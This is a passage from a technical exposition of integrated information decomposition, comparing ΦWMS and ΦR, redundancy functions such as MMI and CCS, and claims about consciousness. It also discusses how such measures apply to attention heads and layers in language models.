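The parity-preserving system has no storage in either part and no transfer between them, although its present state halves the number of possible next states. Storage and transfer can never detect this kind of structure, because each measures information about one part's future at a time and misses information that appears only in both futures together. The two storage values and two transfer entropies cover twelve of the sixteen atoms, all except the four that end in Syn.

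In the shared XOR system, the two transfer entropies add up to 2 bits, twice the information the system carries. Both include Syn→Red, so the sum counts it twice, and subtracting it once corrects the error. Mediano and colleagues used this example in 2019 to explain a known problem with causal density, which is built from the sum of transfer entropies.

The duplication system has a ΦWMS of zero even though one part affects the other. Mediano and colleagues compared ΦWMS with causal density and two other measures of integration, ψ and ΦG, on systems with a single atom. ψ is the synergy that the two present states have about the joint next state. ΦG, or geometric integrated information, is the distance between the system's distribution and the nearest one in which each part's next state depends only on that part's own present. Causal density and ΦG are positive for duplication, but ψ is zero.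 For the parity-preserving system, ψ and ΦWMS are positive, and the other two are zero. All four measures are positive only when a synergy in the present determines what individual parts do next, whether in one part (Syn→Un1 or Syn→Un2) or in both (Syn→Red). Mediano and colleagues conclude that the measures depend on different atoms and so are not different approximations of one quantity called integration.

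### Why ΦWMS can be negative

In the last system in the table, both parts hold the same bit and keep it. Each part stores 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, but the system contains only one bit, so ΦWMS is 1 − 2 = −1.

The same thing happens in any system with enough redundancy. ΦWMS starts with all sixteen atoms and subtracts the four in AIS(X1) and the four in AIS(X2). These two groups share Red→Red, so the formula subtracts it twice after including it once. The net count of each atom in ΦWMS is:

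| | →Red | →Un1 | →Un2 | →Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Un1** | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Un2** | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Syn** | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

ΦWMS is negative whenever Red→Red is larger than the other nine atoms combined. Williams and Beer gave a similar explanation for negative interaction information, which is synergy minus redundancy.

Negative values are hard to interpret in a measure of integration. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) says that integrated information should never be below zero or exceed the information generated by the whole system. The original 2008 measure meets both requirements. It assumes that all present states are equally likely, which makes the parts independent, and independent parts cannot give more information separately than together. ΦWMS uses the states that a system actually visits,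 in which the parts are often correlated, so it can be negative.

### Revised integrated information

The remedy is to add Red→Red back once:

ΦR = ΦWMS + Red→Red

This leaves nine atoms, each counted once. Two are transfer atoms, Un1→Un2 and Un2→Un1. The other seven involve synergy: Syn→Red, Syn→Un1, Syn→Un2, Syn→Syn, Red→Syn, Un1→Syn and Un2→Syn. Of the six modes, ΦR includes transfer, upward causation, downward causation and the synergistic part of storage, but not copying or erasure, so the duplication system still has a ΦR of zero.

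The 2019 preprint called this the "corrected" ΦWMS, and the name ΦR came with the 2021 version. Under MMI, Red→Red is the smallest of four mutual informations, so the whole measure can be calculated from five:

ΦR = TDMI − I(X1;X1′) − I(X2;X2′) + min{ I(X1;X1′), I(X1;X2′), I(X2;X1′), I(X2;X2′) }

The two-part Gaussian system from the worked example shows how the two measures differ. Each next value in that system is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus noise. The noise in the two parts was independent in the worked example, but Mediano and colleagues vary its correlation and plot the result. The values below are in nats, calculated from the same equations as before with MMI and rounded at the end.

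| Noise correlation | TDMI | AIS of each part | ΦWMS | ΦR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.511 | 0.212 | 0.086 | 0.298 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.357 | −0.203 | 0.154 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.479 | −0.447 | 0.032 |

In this system, correlating the noise changes how the parts share the information but leaves the TDMI unchanged. As the noise becomes more similar, the parts become more alike, and each predicts the future almost as well as both together, so the storage in each part rises towards the full TDMI. ΦWMS subtracts this storage twice and drops below zero once the noise correlation passes about 0.15, while ΦR subtracts it once and approaches zero from above. The 2019 preprint reported the same pattern for a system of noisy AND gates, using a decomposition based on unique information instead of MMI.

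The coupling between the parts is the same in all three rows, with every coefficient at 0.4, but ΦR falls by almost 90% from the first row to the last. So a low ΦR can mean either that the parts barely influence each other or that they receive similar input and add little to each other's information.

### Whether ΦR can be negative

In *What it is like to be a bit*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2021) write that ΦR is "guaranteed to be non-negative" because it is a sum of synergy and transfer atoms. That reasoning holds only if the atoms, or at least their sum, are non-negative, and some redundancy rules produce negative atoms. Mediano and colleagues describe ΦR as positive in the examples they calculated but do not give a general proof.

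For two parts under MMI, the result can be derived from the chain rule. We need to show that ΦWMS is never lower than minus the smallest of the four mutual informations that MMI compares. The two storage terms are easy. The TDMI is at least as large as I(X2;X2′), so ΦWMS is at least −I(X1;X1′), and the same holds with the parts exchanged. For the two terms that run from one part to the other, we need two inequalities:

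TDMI ≥ I(X1;X1′) + I(X2;X2′|X1)

I(X2;X2′|X1) ≥ I(X2;X2′) − I(X1;X2′)

The first inequality follows from the chain rule, because dropping X2′ from one term and X1′ from the other can only reduce the total. The second holds because X1 and X2 together carry at least as much information about X2′ as X2 does alone. Combining them gives ΦWMS ≥ −I(X1;X2′), and exchanging the parts gives ΦWMS ≥ −I(X2;X1′). All four limits hold, so adding back the smallest of the four terms always gives a total of at least zero.

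ΦR under MMI also stays within the upper limit from the 2015 paper. It never exceeds the TDMI, because the term added back is never larger than either of the two storage terms subtracted.

The proof covers only the total, and some of the nine atoms in it may be negative. It also depends on MMI, because a rule that assigns less to Red→Red may not add back enough to keep the total from going negative. Finally, it assumes that all the mutual informations come from a single joint distribution. If a researcher estimates each one separately from limited data, errors can break the inequalities and produce a negative ΦR.

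### The whole-brain simulation

Mediano and colleagues also compared ΦWMS and ΦR in a simulation of the human brain. They simulated 83 regions with the Dynamic Mean Field model, which represents each region of the cortex as two interacting populations of neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory. They took the anatomical connections between regions from Human Connectome Project brain scans, and used another model to convert the simulated firing rates into signals like those recorded by functional MRI. As in the irreversibility study described earlier, one parameter, here called G, sets the coupling strength. For each value of G, they calculated both measures for every pair of regions and averaged each measure across the pairs.

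Near G = 2, where firing rates rose sharply, average ΦWMS became strongly negative, while average ΦR was positive and peaked. The simulated brain was therefore least integrated there as measured by ΦWMS, but most integrated as measured by ΦR.

The two measures differ only by Red→Red, so redundancy must also have risen steeply near G = 2, by more than ΦR did. The simulation shows that redundancy and the nine atoms of ΦR can increase together, but it does not settle which measure is right, because that depends on whether redundancy should count against integration. Mediano and colleagues defend ΦR by pointing out that the model fits data from awake people best near G = 2, and that the healthy, conscious brain is thought to need a high level of integration. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes a link between integration and consciousness, so the peak at G = 2 cannot also be independent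 evidence for that link.

### ΦR and the Φ of integrated information theory

IIT has changed its central measure several times, and ΦR derives from an older one, ΦWMS. Luppi and colleagues explain that they chose ΦWMS because it comes from IIT 2.0, the last version of the theory to stay within Shannon's information theory, and ΦID can only decompose mutual information. IIT 3.0 replaced the measure with one that focuses on causes and effects, and IIT 4.0 replaced that one too.

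*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) defines system integrated information, φs, for a system in one particular state. It is calculated from the probabilities with which the system moves from each state to the next. The calculation measures how strongly the current state specifies its own cause and effect, and how much of this is lost when the system is partitioned. φs is the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses at the partition where the system is easiest to divide.

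ΦR differs on each of these points. It is an average over all the states a system visits, and it is symmetrical in time because it consists of mutual informations. Researchers usually calculate it from recordings, without intervening in the system or knowing how it is wired. Two devices with different wiring but the same statistics therefore have the same ΦR, but they can have different φs. This means that the ΦR of a neural network is not an estimate of the quantity that IIT 4.0 associates with consciousness.

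### The proposal that ΦR tracks consciousness

Luppi and colleagues nevertheless propose ΦR as a measure of the level of consciousness, by which they mean what people lose in dreamless sleep and deep anaesthesia and regain on waking. They adopt IIT's idea that integrated information can quantify consciousness, but do not commit to the rest of the theory. In particular, they leave open whether integrated information is consciousness or only accompanies it.

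Luppi and colleagues also propose the ratio of ΦR to the TDMI as a measure of how efficiently a system turns information into consciousness. In the Gaussian system above, this ratio is 0.58 with independent noise and 0.06 at a noise correlation of 0.9. They also suggest that different atoms correspond to different "modes of consciousness". If two creatures had the same ΦR, one through transfer and the other through synergy, their experiences might differ in some broad way. To test this, they suggest looking for changes in the atoms during states such as deep meditation or the loss of the sense of self under LSD.

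The brain-imaging evidence comes from *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024), first released as a preprint in 2020. According to the 2021 article's summary of the main result, ΦR between the same sets of brain regions was lower both in people under the anaesthetic propofol and in patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after brain injury. It rose again when the anaesthetised participants woke up. ΦWMS showed no such shared reduction.

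The agreement between the two groups is useful because a drug and an injury disrupt the brain in very different ways. The recovery after anaesthesia also makes it less likely that the result only reflects lasting damage. However, propofol and brain injury change many features of brain activity at once, and a measure can track the level of consciousness without being related to what produces it. The result was also part of the argument for choosing ΦR over ΦWMS, so confirming it would require new data. The study supports a marker that separates conscious from unconscious states in human brains.

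Using ΦR as a marker of consciousness is much harder to justify in artificial neural networks than in humans. In humans, researchers can check ΦR against other evidence of consciousness, such as whether a person responds to instructions or describes an experience afterwards. There is no agreed criterion for neural networks, so nobody can tell whether a given value of ΦR means the same thing in a network as it does in a brain.

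High values of ΦR are also easy to produce. Suppose the two parts of the earlier swap system are computer registers, each holding 1,000 random bits. Neither register's present state predicts its own next state, so both storage terms are zero, as is the term that MMI adds back. The TDMI is 2,000 bits, and so is ΦR. This is the highest possible ratio of ΦR to TDMI, and longer registers would raise ΦR without limit. Luppi and colleagues write that, if integrated information is a valid measure of consciousness, a system needs only one of ΦR's atoms to be non-zero to be conscious. The registers would then be conscious, as would the two-bit copy system. The value of ΦR alone cannot settle whether to accept this conclusion or doubt the assumption.

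ΦR also depends heavily on the choice of time step. After two swaps, each register has its original contents back. If a researcher records the same system at every second step, each part therefore appears only to store its own 1,000 bits, and ΦR is zero. *What it is like to be a bit* lists the right scale in time and space as an open question for brains, where researchers have at least some idea of how fast neurons and regions operate. In a language model, the step could be a token or a layer, and the choice of parts is also open, so a single network has many values of ΦR.

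## How the choice of redundancy function changes the synergy reported

ΦR depends on only one of the lattice's seven redundancy values, that of Red→Red, while Syn→Syn depends on all seven. Two researchers with the same data can therefore agree on ΦR and still report very different amounts of synergy if they use different redundancy functions.

### What the data settle

Mediano and colleagues distinguish the formal decomposition, which is the same under every rule, from the numerical values of the atoms, which are not. The data do limit what a rule can do, however. In PID they fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, and ΦID has a similar constraint. Take the four mutual informations between single parts, subtract the four between a single part and a pair, and add the TDMI. Most atoms cancel, which leaves

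(Red→Red + Syn→Syn) − (Red→Syn + Syn→Red)

If a redundancy function raises Red→Syn without changing Red→Red or Syn→Red, it must raise Syn→Syn by the same amount. A large Syn→Syn can therefore result from a definition that assigns high values to redundancy rather than from the system itself.

### What each rule assumes

MMI takes the smaller mutual information as the redundancy, so it assumes that the weaker source never has any unique information.

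Common change in surprisal (CCS), which Robin Ince proposed in 2017, compares the sources outcome by outcome. The surprisal of an outcome is −log p, so unlikely outcomes have high surprisal. A source changes the surprisal of outcome y by

i(x;y) = log [p(y|x) / p(y)]

The friend in the earlier example calls a coin toss wrongly a quarter of the time. A correct call raises the probability of the actual result from 1/2 to 3/4, which provides 0.58 bits of information. A wrong call lowers it to 1/4, which provides −1 bit. Averaged over all calls, this gives the 0.19 bits of mutual information found earlier.

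With two sources, CCS calculates the overlap between their effects on each outcome:

c = i(x1;y) + i(x2;y) − i(x1,x2;y)

The common change in surprisal (CCS) measure counts the local co-information, c, only if it has the same sign as all three changes in the target's surprisal: one from each source alone and one from both together. It then averages the result over all outcomes. Two sources are redundant under CCS to the extent that they change the surprisal of the same outcomes in the same direction.

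A third approach starts from unique information. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2014. They define the unique information of X1 as the smallest value of I(X1;Y|X2) across all joint distributions that preserve each source's own relationship with the target. This assumes that unique and redundant information do not depend on how the two sources relate to each other. The definition is motivated by the idea that X1 has no unique information about Y if someone who sees only X2 can do at least as well as someone who sees only X1 in every decision that depends on Y.

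### Barrett's argument for MMI

In 2015 Adam Barrett showed that, for Gaussian variables with a single target variable, a broad class of redundancy functions gives the same answer as MMI.

Suppose X1 has correlation a with the target Y, X2 has correlation c, and X1 is the weaker predictor. For Gaussian variables, we can always construct a second system with the same two correlations in which X1 is just a noisy copy of X2, by giving the sources a correlation of a/c. In the second system, X1 adds no information about Y beyond what X2 provides, so I(X1,X2;Y) equals I(X2;Y). The PID equations give the difference between these two quantities as Un1 + Syn. If atoms cannot be negative, Un1 and Syn must both be zero in this system.

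Many rules, including Bertschinger and colleagues', make unique information depend only on how each source relates to the target. Those relationships are the same in both systems, so Un1 is zero in the original system too. The redundancy then equals I(X1;Y), the smaller of the two mutual informations.

This is a good reason to use MMI for PID with Gaussian data, but it covers only part of ΦID. If each part is a single Gaussian variable, four of the seven redundancy values have a single variable as the target. Two others, {1}{2}→{12} and {12}→{1}{2}, have a pair as the target, and the argument can fail for them. For example, if X1 predicts only X1′ and X2 predicts only X2′, no correlation between X1 and X2 makes one a noisy copy of the other. The seventh value, {1}{2}→{1}{2}, has two separate targets, so a result about one target does not determine it.

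MMI is also convenient. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues call it the only choice with a closed-form solution for Gaussian variables, although Jim Kay and Ince published exact Gaussian decompositions under a different PID rule in 2018.

### Two independent units

The simplest case in which MMI goes wrong is a pair of independent units. The first unit's present state carries m1 nats of information about its own next state, the second's carries m2 nats about its own, and neither carries any information about the other unit. The derivation below follows from the definitions and is not taken from a published source.

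Since the units are independent, I(X1;X1′) = m1, I(X2;X2′) = m2 and the two cross terms are zero. Adding the other unit to either side of a mutual information changes nothing, except that the TDMI is m1 + m2. Let m be the smaller of m1 and m2. MMI then gives these lattice values:

| I∩ | {1}{2} | {1} | {2} | {12} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{1}{2}** | 0 | 0 | 0 | m |
| **{1}** | 0 | m1 | 0 | m1 |
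| **{2}** | 0 | 0 | m2 | m2 |
| **{12}** | m | m1 | m2 | m1 + m2 |

Möbius inversion then gives the atoms:

Red→Red = 0

Un1→Un1 = m1 and Un2→Un2 = m2

Red→Syn = m

Un1→Syn = m1 − (Un1→Un1) − (Red→Syn) = m1 − m1 − m = −m

Un2→Syn = m2 − m2 − m = −m

Syn→Red = m

Syn→Un1 = m1 − (Un1→Un1) − (Syn→Red) = −m

Syn→Un2 = m2 − m2 − m = −m

The remaining atoms below the top are zero. The atoms found so far add up to m1 + m2 + 2m − 4m, and the total must be m1 + m2, so

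Syn→Syn = 2m

If the units are equally predictable (m1 = m2 = m), the synergy between them under MMI equals the information in the whole system. Four atoms of −m and two of m together offset this synergy.

ΦR is still correctly zero. The transfer atoms are zero, and the synergistic atoms in ΦR add up to 2m + 2m − 4m = 0. The formula for ΦR gives the same result without computing any atoms, since m1 + m2 − m1 − m2 + 0 = 0.

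The error comes from the two nodes that Barrett's argument does not cover. At {1}{2}→{12}, each unit provides at least m nats about the joint next state, so MMI counts m nats as shared even though the units provide information about different things. The same happens in reverse at {12}→{1}{2}. Each overcount adds m nats to Syn→Syn.

CCS gives zero redundancy for independent units because the joint change in surprisal is always the sum of the two separate changes, so c is zero for every outcome. The rule of Bertschinger and colleagues also gives zero redundancy between the units about the joint next state. With Red→Red also zero, the only nonzero atoms are Un1→Un1 = m1 and Un2→Un2 = m2, as expected.

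Galeano Muñoz and colleagues test their estimator on a "decoupled" Gaussian system that is close to this case. Each unit's next value is its present value times 0.7 or 0.8, plus noise, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two noise terms. They report how accurately the estimator recovers the atoms, but the true MMI values can also be calculated from these parameters. The TDMI is 0.850 nats, Syn→Syn is 0.647 and ΦR is 0.024. Without the noise correlation, Syn→Syn would be 0.673 out of 0.847, exactly twice the smaller storage value, and ΦR would be zero. Their larger decoupled systems, with 3, 5 or 10 variables per part, have no correlation between the parts, so the formula applies to them exactly. A better estimator would not remove the large Syn→Syn, because it is the correct value under MMI.

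The problem is easy to miss in test systems that contain only one atom. If only one unit carries information, the smaller of m1 and m2 is zero, so the error is also zero. Real recordings usually contain many units that predict their own future, so ranking pairs by Syn→Syn under MMI may largely reflect how predictable the units are. This matters for the language-model findings based on this atom. One check is to pair a unit's recording with another unit's recording from a separate run. This keeps both storage values but removes the interaction, so any remaining Syn→Syn is a baseline.

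Results from heartbeat and breathing recordings show why a baseline would be useful. In the same *Fantasia* data that Mediano and colleagues used, Galeano Muñoz and colleagues found that the largest atoms were the two Un→Un storage atoms and Syn→Syn. Syn→Red made up most of the transfer entropy in both directions, which they interpret as transfer that is synergistic at the source and redundant at the target. Two unrelated signals would also have large positive values for all of these atoms under MMI. However, older participants had higher storage but lower Syn→Red, which suggests that the result is not only an artefact, because in independent signals Syn→Red would rise if both storage values did. The transfer entropy itself is unaffected because it is zero for independent units under every rule.

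### What a negative atom can mean

An atom can be negative even though mutual information never is, as the independent units show. The value at {1}→{12} is m1. Below it are {1}→{1}, with a value of m1, and {1}{2}→{12}, with a value of m. These two do not overlap, because the value at {1}{2}→{1}, the highest node below both, is zero. Together they account for m1 + m nats, but {1}→{12} contains only m1, so Un1→Syn must be −m.

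MMI values never fall as one moves up the lattice, but this does not rule out such a conflict. Non-negative atoms require a stronger property, total monotonicity, which ensures that the separate contents of lower nodes always fit inside the nodes above them. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues point out that MMI lacks this property in ΦID, and they list negative atoms among the limits of their method.

Under CCS, a negative contribution to redundancy can represent shared misinformation. When both friends call the coin wrongly, for example, each makes the actual result seem less likely. MMI computes redundancy only from average information, which is never negative, so negative atoms under MMI can't be read this way. A value of −0.5 nats for Un1→Syn under MMI means that the rule has assigned too much information to other atoms, so the negative atoms must be reported alongside the positive ones.

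Some sums of atoms are correct whichever redundancy function is used. Storage, transfer entropy and the TDMI are such sums, because each is a mutual information or a difference between mutual informations. An average of only the positive atoms, or the value of Syn→Syn alone, can change with the function.

### Redundancy rules as priors

Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a redundancy rule to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. No single prior suits every problem, so researchers choose one that fits the question and test whether their conclusions hold under a different one. Mediano and colleagues recommend doing the same with redundancy rules, and they repeat their own empirical analyses with CCS. They also cite a study of real and simulated neuronal data in which CCS agreed well with two other PID rules, one based on Bertschinger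 and colleagues' measure of unique information.

The advice is sensible, but the comparison with priors is imperfect. With enough data, two reasonable priors usually lead to almost the same conclusion, but MMI and CCS define redundancy differently, so they give different results for two independent units even when every probability is known exactly.

The strongest evidence of agreement is that ΦR under MMI and ΦR under CCS have a rank correlation of 0.95 across the 1,053 datasets described earlier. This supports using ΦR to rank systems by integration, but it is weak evidence of agreement on single atoms. ΦR is ΦWMS plus Red→Red, and ΦWMS is the same under both rules, so the two versions can differ only in Red→Red. That is one of the seven redundancy values, and it is not one of the two that cause the error for independent units.

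For example, in a collection of independent pairs, ΦR would be zero for every pair under both MMI and CCS, but Syn→Syn would range from small to large under MMI and stay at zero under CCS. A rank correlation also ignores differences in scale, so two rules could rank systems identically and still give different amounts of synergy for each. A claim about Syn→Syn therefore requires comparing Syn→Syn itself under several rules, on the data in question.

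### Starting from synergy

The 2026 proposal by Liardi and colleagues does away with the redundancy function. It defines synergy first and lets redundancy follow from the equations.

For one target, the definition uses two simplified models. The target depends only on X1 in the first, with probabilities p(y|x1), and only on X2 in the second, with probabilities p(y|x2). Blending them means multiplying p(y|x1)^t by p(y|x2)^(1−t) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The synergy is the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and any such blend. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's, so it is zero only when the model is exactly right. Liardi and colleagues take this definition from a 2019 paper by Niu and Quinn and extend it to several targets.

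The method calculates Syn→Syn from four models, each of which removes only the direct link between one present state and one next state. Syn→Syn is the distance from the true distribution to the best blend of these models. Four similar distances, each for a subsystem of three variables, fix sums of two atoms, such as Syn→Red + Syn→Un1. Two more distances treat both present states or both next states as a single variable. These seven values, as many as a redundancy rule would supply, determine all sixteen atoms when combined with the nine mutual informations.

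Liardi and colleagues tested the method on systems with known decompositions. It assigned all of the XOR system's information to Syn→Un1 and all of the parity-preserving system's information to Syn→Syn. For two bits that each flip at every step, it found only unique information. In ten Gaussian systems, each built to isolate one atom, the intended atom grew with coupling strength and the others stayed near zero.

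These tests do not include two noisy independent units, but the equations can be solved for that case. Syn→Syn is zero, because one of the four models removes the link between X2 and X1′, which was never there, and so fits perfectly. The other atoms are less reassuring. The three-variable distances are also zero, so

Syn→Red + Syn→Un1 = 0

Syn→Red + Syn→Un2 = 0

However, the distance d that treats both next states as one variable is not zero, because each single-source model omits one unit's storage and no blend of these models fully recovers both. With Syn→Syn at zero, d equals Syn→Red + Syn→Un1 + Syn→Un2. The only solution is Syn→Red = −d and Syn→Un1 = Syn→Un2 = d.

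The table compares the rules for two independent Gaussian units, each correlated at 0.8 with its own next value. Each unit's storage is then 0.511, and d is −ln(1 − 0.8²/4) = 0.174. All values are in nats and follow from the definitions. Where a row covers several atoms, the value applies to each one.

| Atoms | MMI | CCS | Geometric synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn→Syn | 1.022 | 0 | 0 |
| Red→Syn, Syn→Red | 0.511 | 0 | −0.174 |
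| Un1→Syn, Un2→Syn, Syn→Un1, Syn→Un2 | −0.511 | 0 | 0.174 |
| Un1→Un1, Un2→Un2 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.162 |
| Un1→Un2, Un2→Un1 | 0 | 0 | −0.349 |
| Red→Un1, Red→Un2, Un1→Red, Un2→Red | 0 | 0 | 0.349 |
| Red→Red | 0 | 0 | −0.349 |
| ΦR, as a sum of atoms | 0 | 0 | −0.349 |

The geometric method removes the false Syn→Syn but gives negative transfer between units that do not interact and makes ΦR negative. These negative values did not appear with the flipping bits because that system has no noise. An equal blend of the two single-source models reproduces its true distribution exactly, so d is zero.

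Defining synergy first still requires choosing how to blend the simplified models and how to measure the distance from them. Liardi and colleagues considered a seemingly simpler definition that removes only the three-way interaction between the sources and the target, but rejected it because it would not split mutual information into parts that add up. Additivity is a reasonable criterion, but other definitions of synergy could also meet it.

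The method requires every combination of states to have a nonzero probability. Researchers can often meet this requirement by adding a tiny probability to the combinations that have none. For continuous variables, the method currently works only with Gaussian distributions. Liardi and colleagues therefore sorted the values of a chaotic system into bins, and for share prices they used a Gaussian copula, which models the dependence between variables as Gaussian without requiring each variable to be Gaussian.

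The analysis of share prices from 421 S&P 500 companies between 2010 and 2026 shows how negative atoms affect the interpretation of real data. As the gap between the present and the predicted future grew, Syn→Syn fell and Syn→Red rose towards zero. Liardi and colleagues suggest that the market gradually absorbs short-term synergy into shared information, but the rise in Syn→Red could reflect fading predictability alone, without any conversion of synergy into redundancy. Syn→Red was negative, so it shrank in magnitude as it rose towards zero, just as Syn→Syn shrank. Independent series also have a negative Syn→Red under this method, and it approaches zero as they become harder to predict.

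## Turning network activations into data the method can use

ΦID requires a joint probability distribution over the states of two parts at two moments. A neural network produces thousands of activations per token, so a researcher first has to decide which activations form a part, what number or vector represents that part, and what counts as a time step. Riedl and Rosas point out that the theory does not specify these choices.

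### Which units count as parts

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* treats attention heads as parts because their role resembles that of distinct brain regions. One of its models is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. In that model, the experts are the parts. Neither choice covers the ordinary multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons that follow the heads in each layer and hold a large share of a transformer's parameters.

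Zhang, Shen and colleagues (*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, 2026) recorded attention heads, MLPs and whole layers, and found that the choice of what to record affects the result. For MLPs alone, synergy gradually became more prominent with depth. When they added each layer's attention output to its MLP output, synergy peaked more sharply in the middle and later-middle layers.

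In recurrent networks, the parts can be single numbers in the hidden state or groups of them. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) studies a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update using the same small network. Each cell holds several numbers, called channels, and the channels are the parts.

Grouping neurons into larger parts leaves fewer parts to analyse, but ΦID cannot detect what happens inside a part. For example, if a neuron's next state is the XOR of two other neurons, the dependence counts as synergy when those two neurons are separate parts, but as storage when all three neurons belong to one part.

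### What number stands for a part

A head's output for each token is a vector. Both language-model studies replace it with its length, or L2 norm:

a(t) = √(o₁² + o₂² + … )

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the numbers in the output vector at token t. Each head then has a single time series, which saves memory and makes it practical to compare every pair.

The norm keeps the output's length and discards its direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have length 5. If a head produces the first vector when a statement is true and the second when it is false, its series never changes, and every mutual information that involves it is zero. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core* acknowledges that the norm is a simplification. The norm also measures the output before the model multiplies it by the matrix that writes it into the token's vector, so an output with a large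 norm may have little effect on the rest of the network.

Taking the norm can also move information from one atom to another. In a constructed example, a head outputs s times the vector (1, 0) plus k times the vector (0.6, 0.8), where s and k are independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| s | k | Output | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 |
| +1 | −1 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.89 |
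| −1 | +1 | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1.6, −0.8) | 1.79 |

Both signs can be recovered from the full output, but its length shows only whether they match. Suppose that s stays the same from step to step while k changes at random, and that a second head produces a long output when k is +1 and a short one when k is −1. With the full vectors, only the first head stores s, so the pair has one bit in Un1→Un1 and nothing in the other atoms. With the lengths, the first head shows whether s and k match, and the second shows k. Neither length predicts anything by itself, but together they give s both before and after the step. This is the parity-preserving system described earlier, so taking the norm has changed one bit of storage in the first head into one bit of synergy between the two heads, in Syn→Syn.

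Real attention heads are more complicated than this example, but any two signals whose directions are not at right angles affect the norm in this way to some degree. Repeating an analysis with a different summary of the same outputs would show how much of the measured synergy depends on using the norm.

One alternative is a projection, which measures how far the output points in a chosen direction. Projecting (3, 4) and (−3, −4) onto (0.6, 0.8) gives 5 and −5, which preserves the difference in sign. Projecting them onto (0.8, −0.6) gives 0 for both, so the researcher has to know which direction matters. Using the full vector avoids having to choose a direction, but mutual information is much harder to estimate in many dimensions.

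### What counts as a time step

Brain activity unfolds over time, whereas a transformer has two natural sequences that could serve as its time axis: the tokens it generates and the layers that each token passes through.

If each token is a time step, a 100-token response gives 99 transitions, and heads in different layers act within the same step. When a head in layer 5 influences one in layer 10 while the model processes a token, the influence appears in ΦID as a correlation between simultaneous states, not as a transfer. Early layers never receive the output of later ones, so information that seems to flow from a late layer to an early one at the next step has passed through the token the model generated.

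If each layer is a time step, heads can't be the parts, because head 3 in layer 6 is not a continuation of head 3 in layer 5. The numbers in a token's vector do continue, since each layer adds its output to the vector it receives:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output of layer l and m(l) its MLP output. The addition makes storage likely whatever the layer computes. Each layer also has its own weights, so a researcher has to estimate a separate distribution for each pair of neighbouring layers, using many tokens or texts, instead of pooling the steps of a single run.

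Recurrent networks fit the method best because they apply the same weights at every step and their hidden state holds everything they retain from earlier inputs.

The researcher must also choose the time step. In the earlier swap example, recording only every second step made transfer look like storage. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025), which measured ΦR between electrodes, tried seven window widths between 1 and 64 milliseconds. Riedl and Rosas recommend that researchers state their time lag and report results for at least one other lag.

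### The pairwise recipe

Even with one series per unit, a network with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and sixteen atoms for each pair. The usual way to reduce this to one number per head comes from brain imaging. Luppi's group introduced it in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022). In their later study of consciousness, Luppi and colleagues again calculated the atoms for every pair among 454 brain regions. The recipe has four steps:

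1. Calculate Syn→Syn and Red→Red for every pair of units.
2. For each unit, average both atoms over all the pairs it belongs to.
3. Rank the units by average synergy, and separately by average redundancy.
4. Subtract each unit's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

The result is the synergy-redundancy rank. For example, suppose three units have these values in nats:

| Pair | Syn→Syn | Red→Red |
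|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.04 |

With 1 as the lowest rank, the remaining steps give:

| Unit | Average Syn→Syn | Average Red→Red | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.06 | 3 | 1 | +2 |

C is the most synergistic unit and A is the most redundant. Zhang and colleagues subtract the averages instead of the ranks, which would give −0.04 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.19 for C. B would then count as slightly synergistic rather than neutral.

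Ranks are convenient when synergy and redundancy have very different scales, but they discard the size of the effect. If every Syn→Syn value in the example were a hundred times smaller, the ranks would be the same. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core* also rescales each model's ranks to run from 0 to 1, so a model with large differences between its layers can look the same as one with tiny differences.

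The rank differences always add up to zero, so some units in any network will come out as synergistic and others as redundant unless the two rankings agree exactly. This can happen even if the units never interact. Under MMI, Syn→Syn for two independent units is twice the smaller of their storage values. Three independent units that store 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 nats would have average synergies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the least predictable unit would rank lowest in synergy. The choice of redundancy rule therefore matters here too, and sources disagree about which rule the language-model analysis used. The methods section of *A Brain-like Synergistic Core* gives Williams and Beer's rule, while Riedl and Rosas describe the same analysis as using MMI.

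The recipe also misses any synergy that needs three or more units, such as the XOR of three bits described earlier. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) found a less artificial case in systems that combine pairwise and group interactions. Synergy emerged only at the group level, and low-order measures of behaviour did not detect it. A low synergy-redundancy rank therefore does not show that a head works alone. Analysing triples would catch some of what pairs miss, but 1,000 heads form about 166 million triples, each with 324 atoms. Riedl and Rosas suggest grouping heads into a few functional modules, which makes exact calculation feasible but hides the interactions within each module.

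### Choosing a partition for ΦR

To calculate ΦR for a whole state vector, a researcher has to divide it into two parts, and finding the division that loses the least information can take a long search. A computer could check all 2,047 possible divisions of a vector of 12 numbers, but a vector of 4,096 numbers has too many to check, since the count has more than 1,000 digits.

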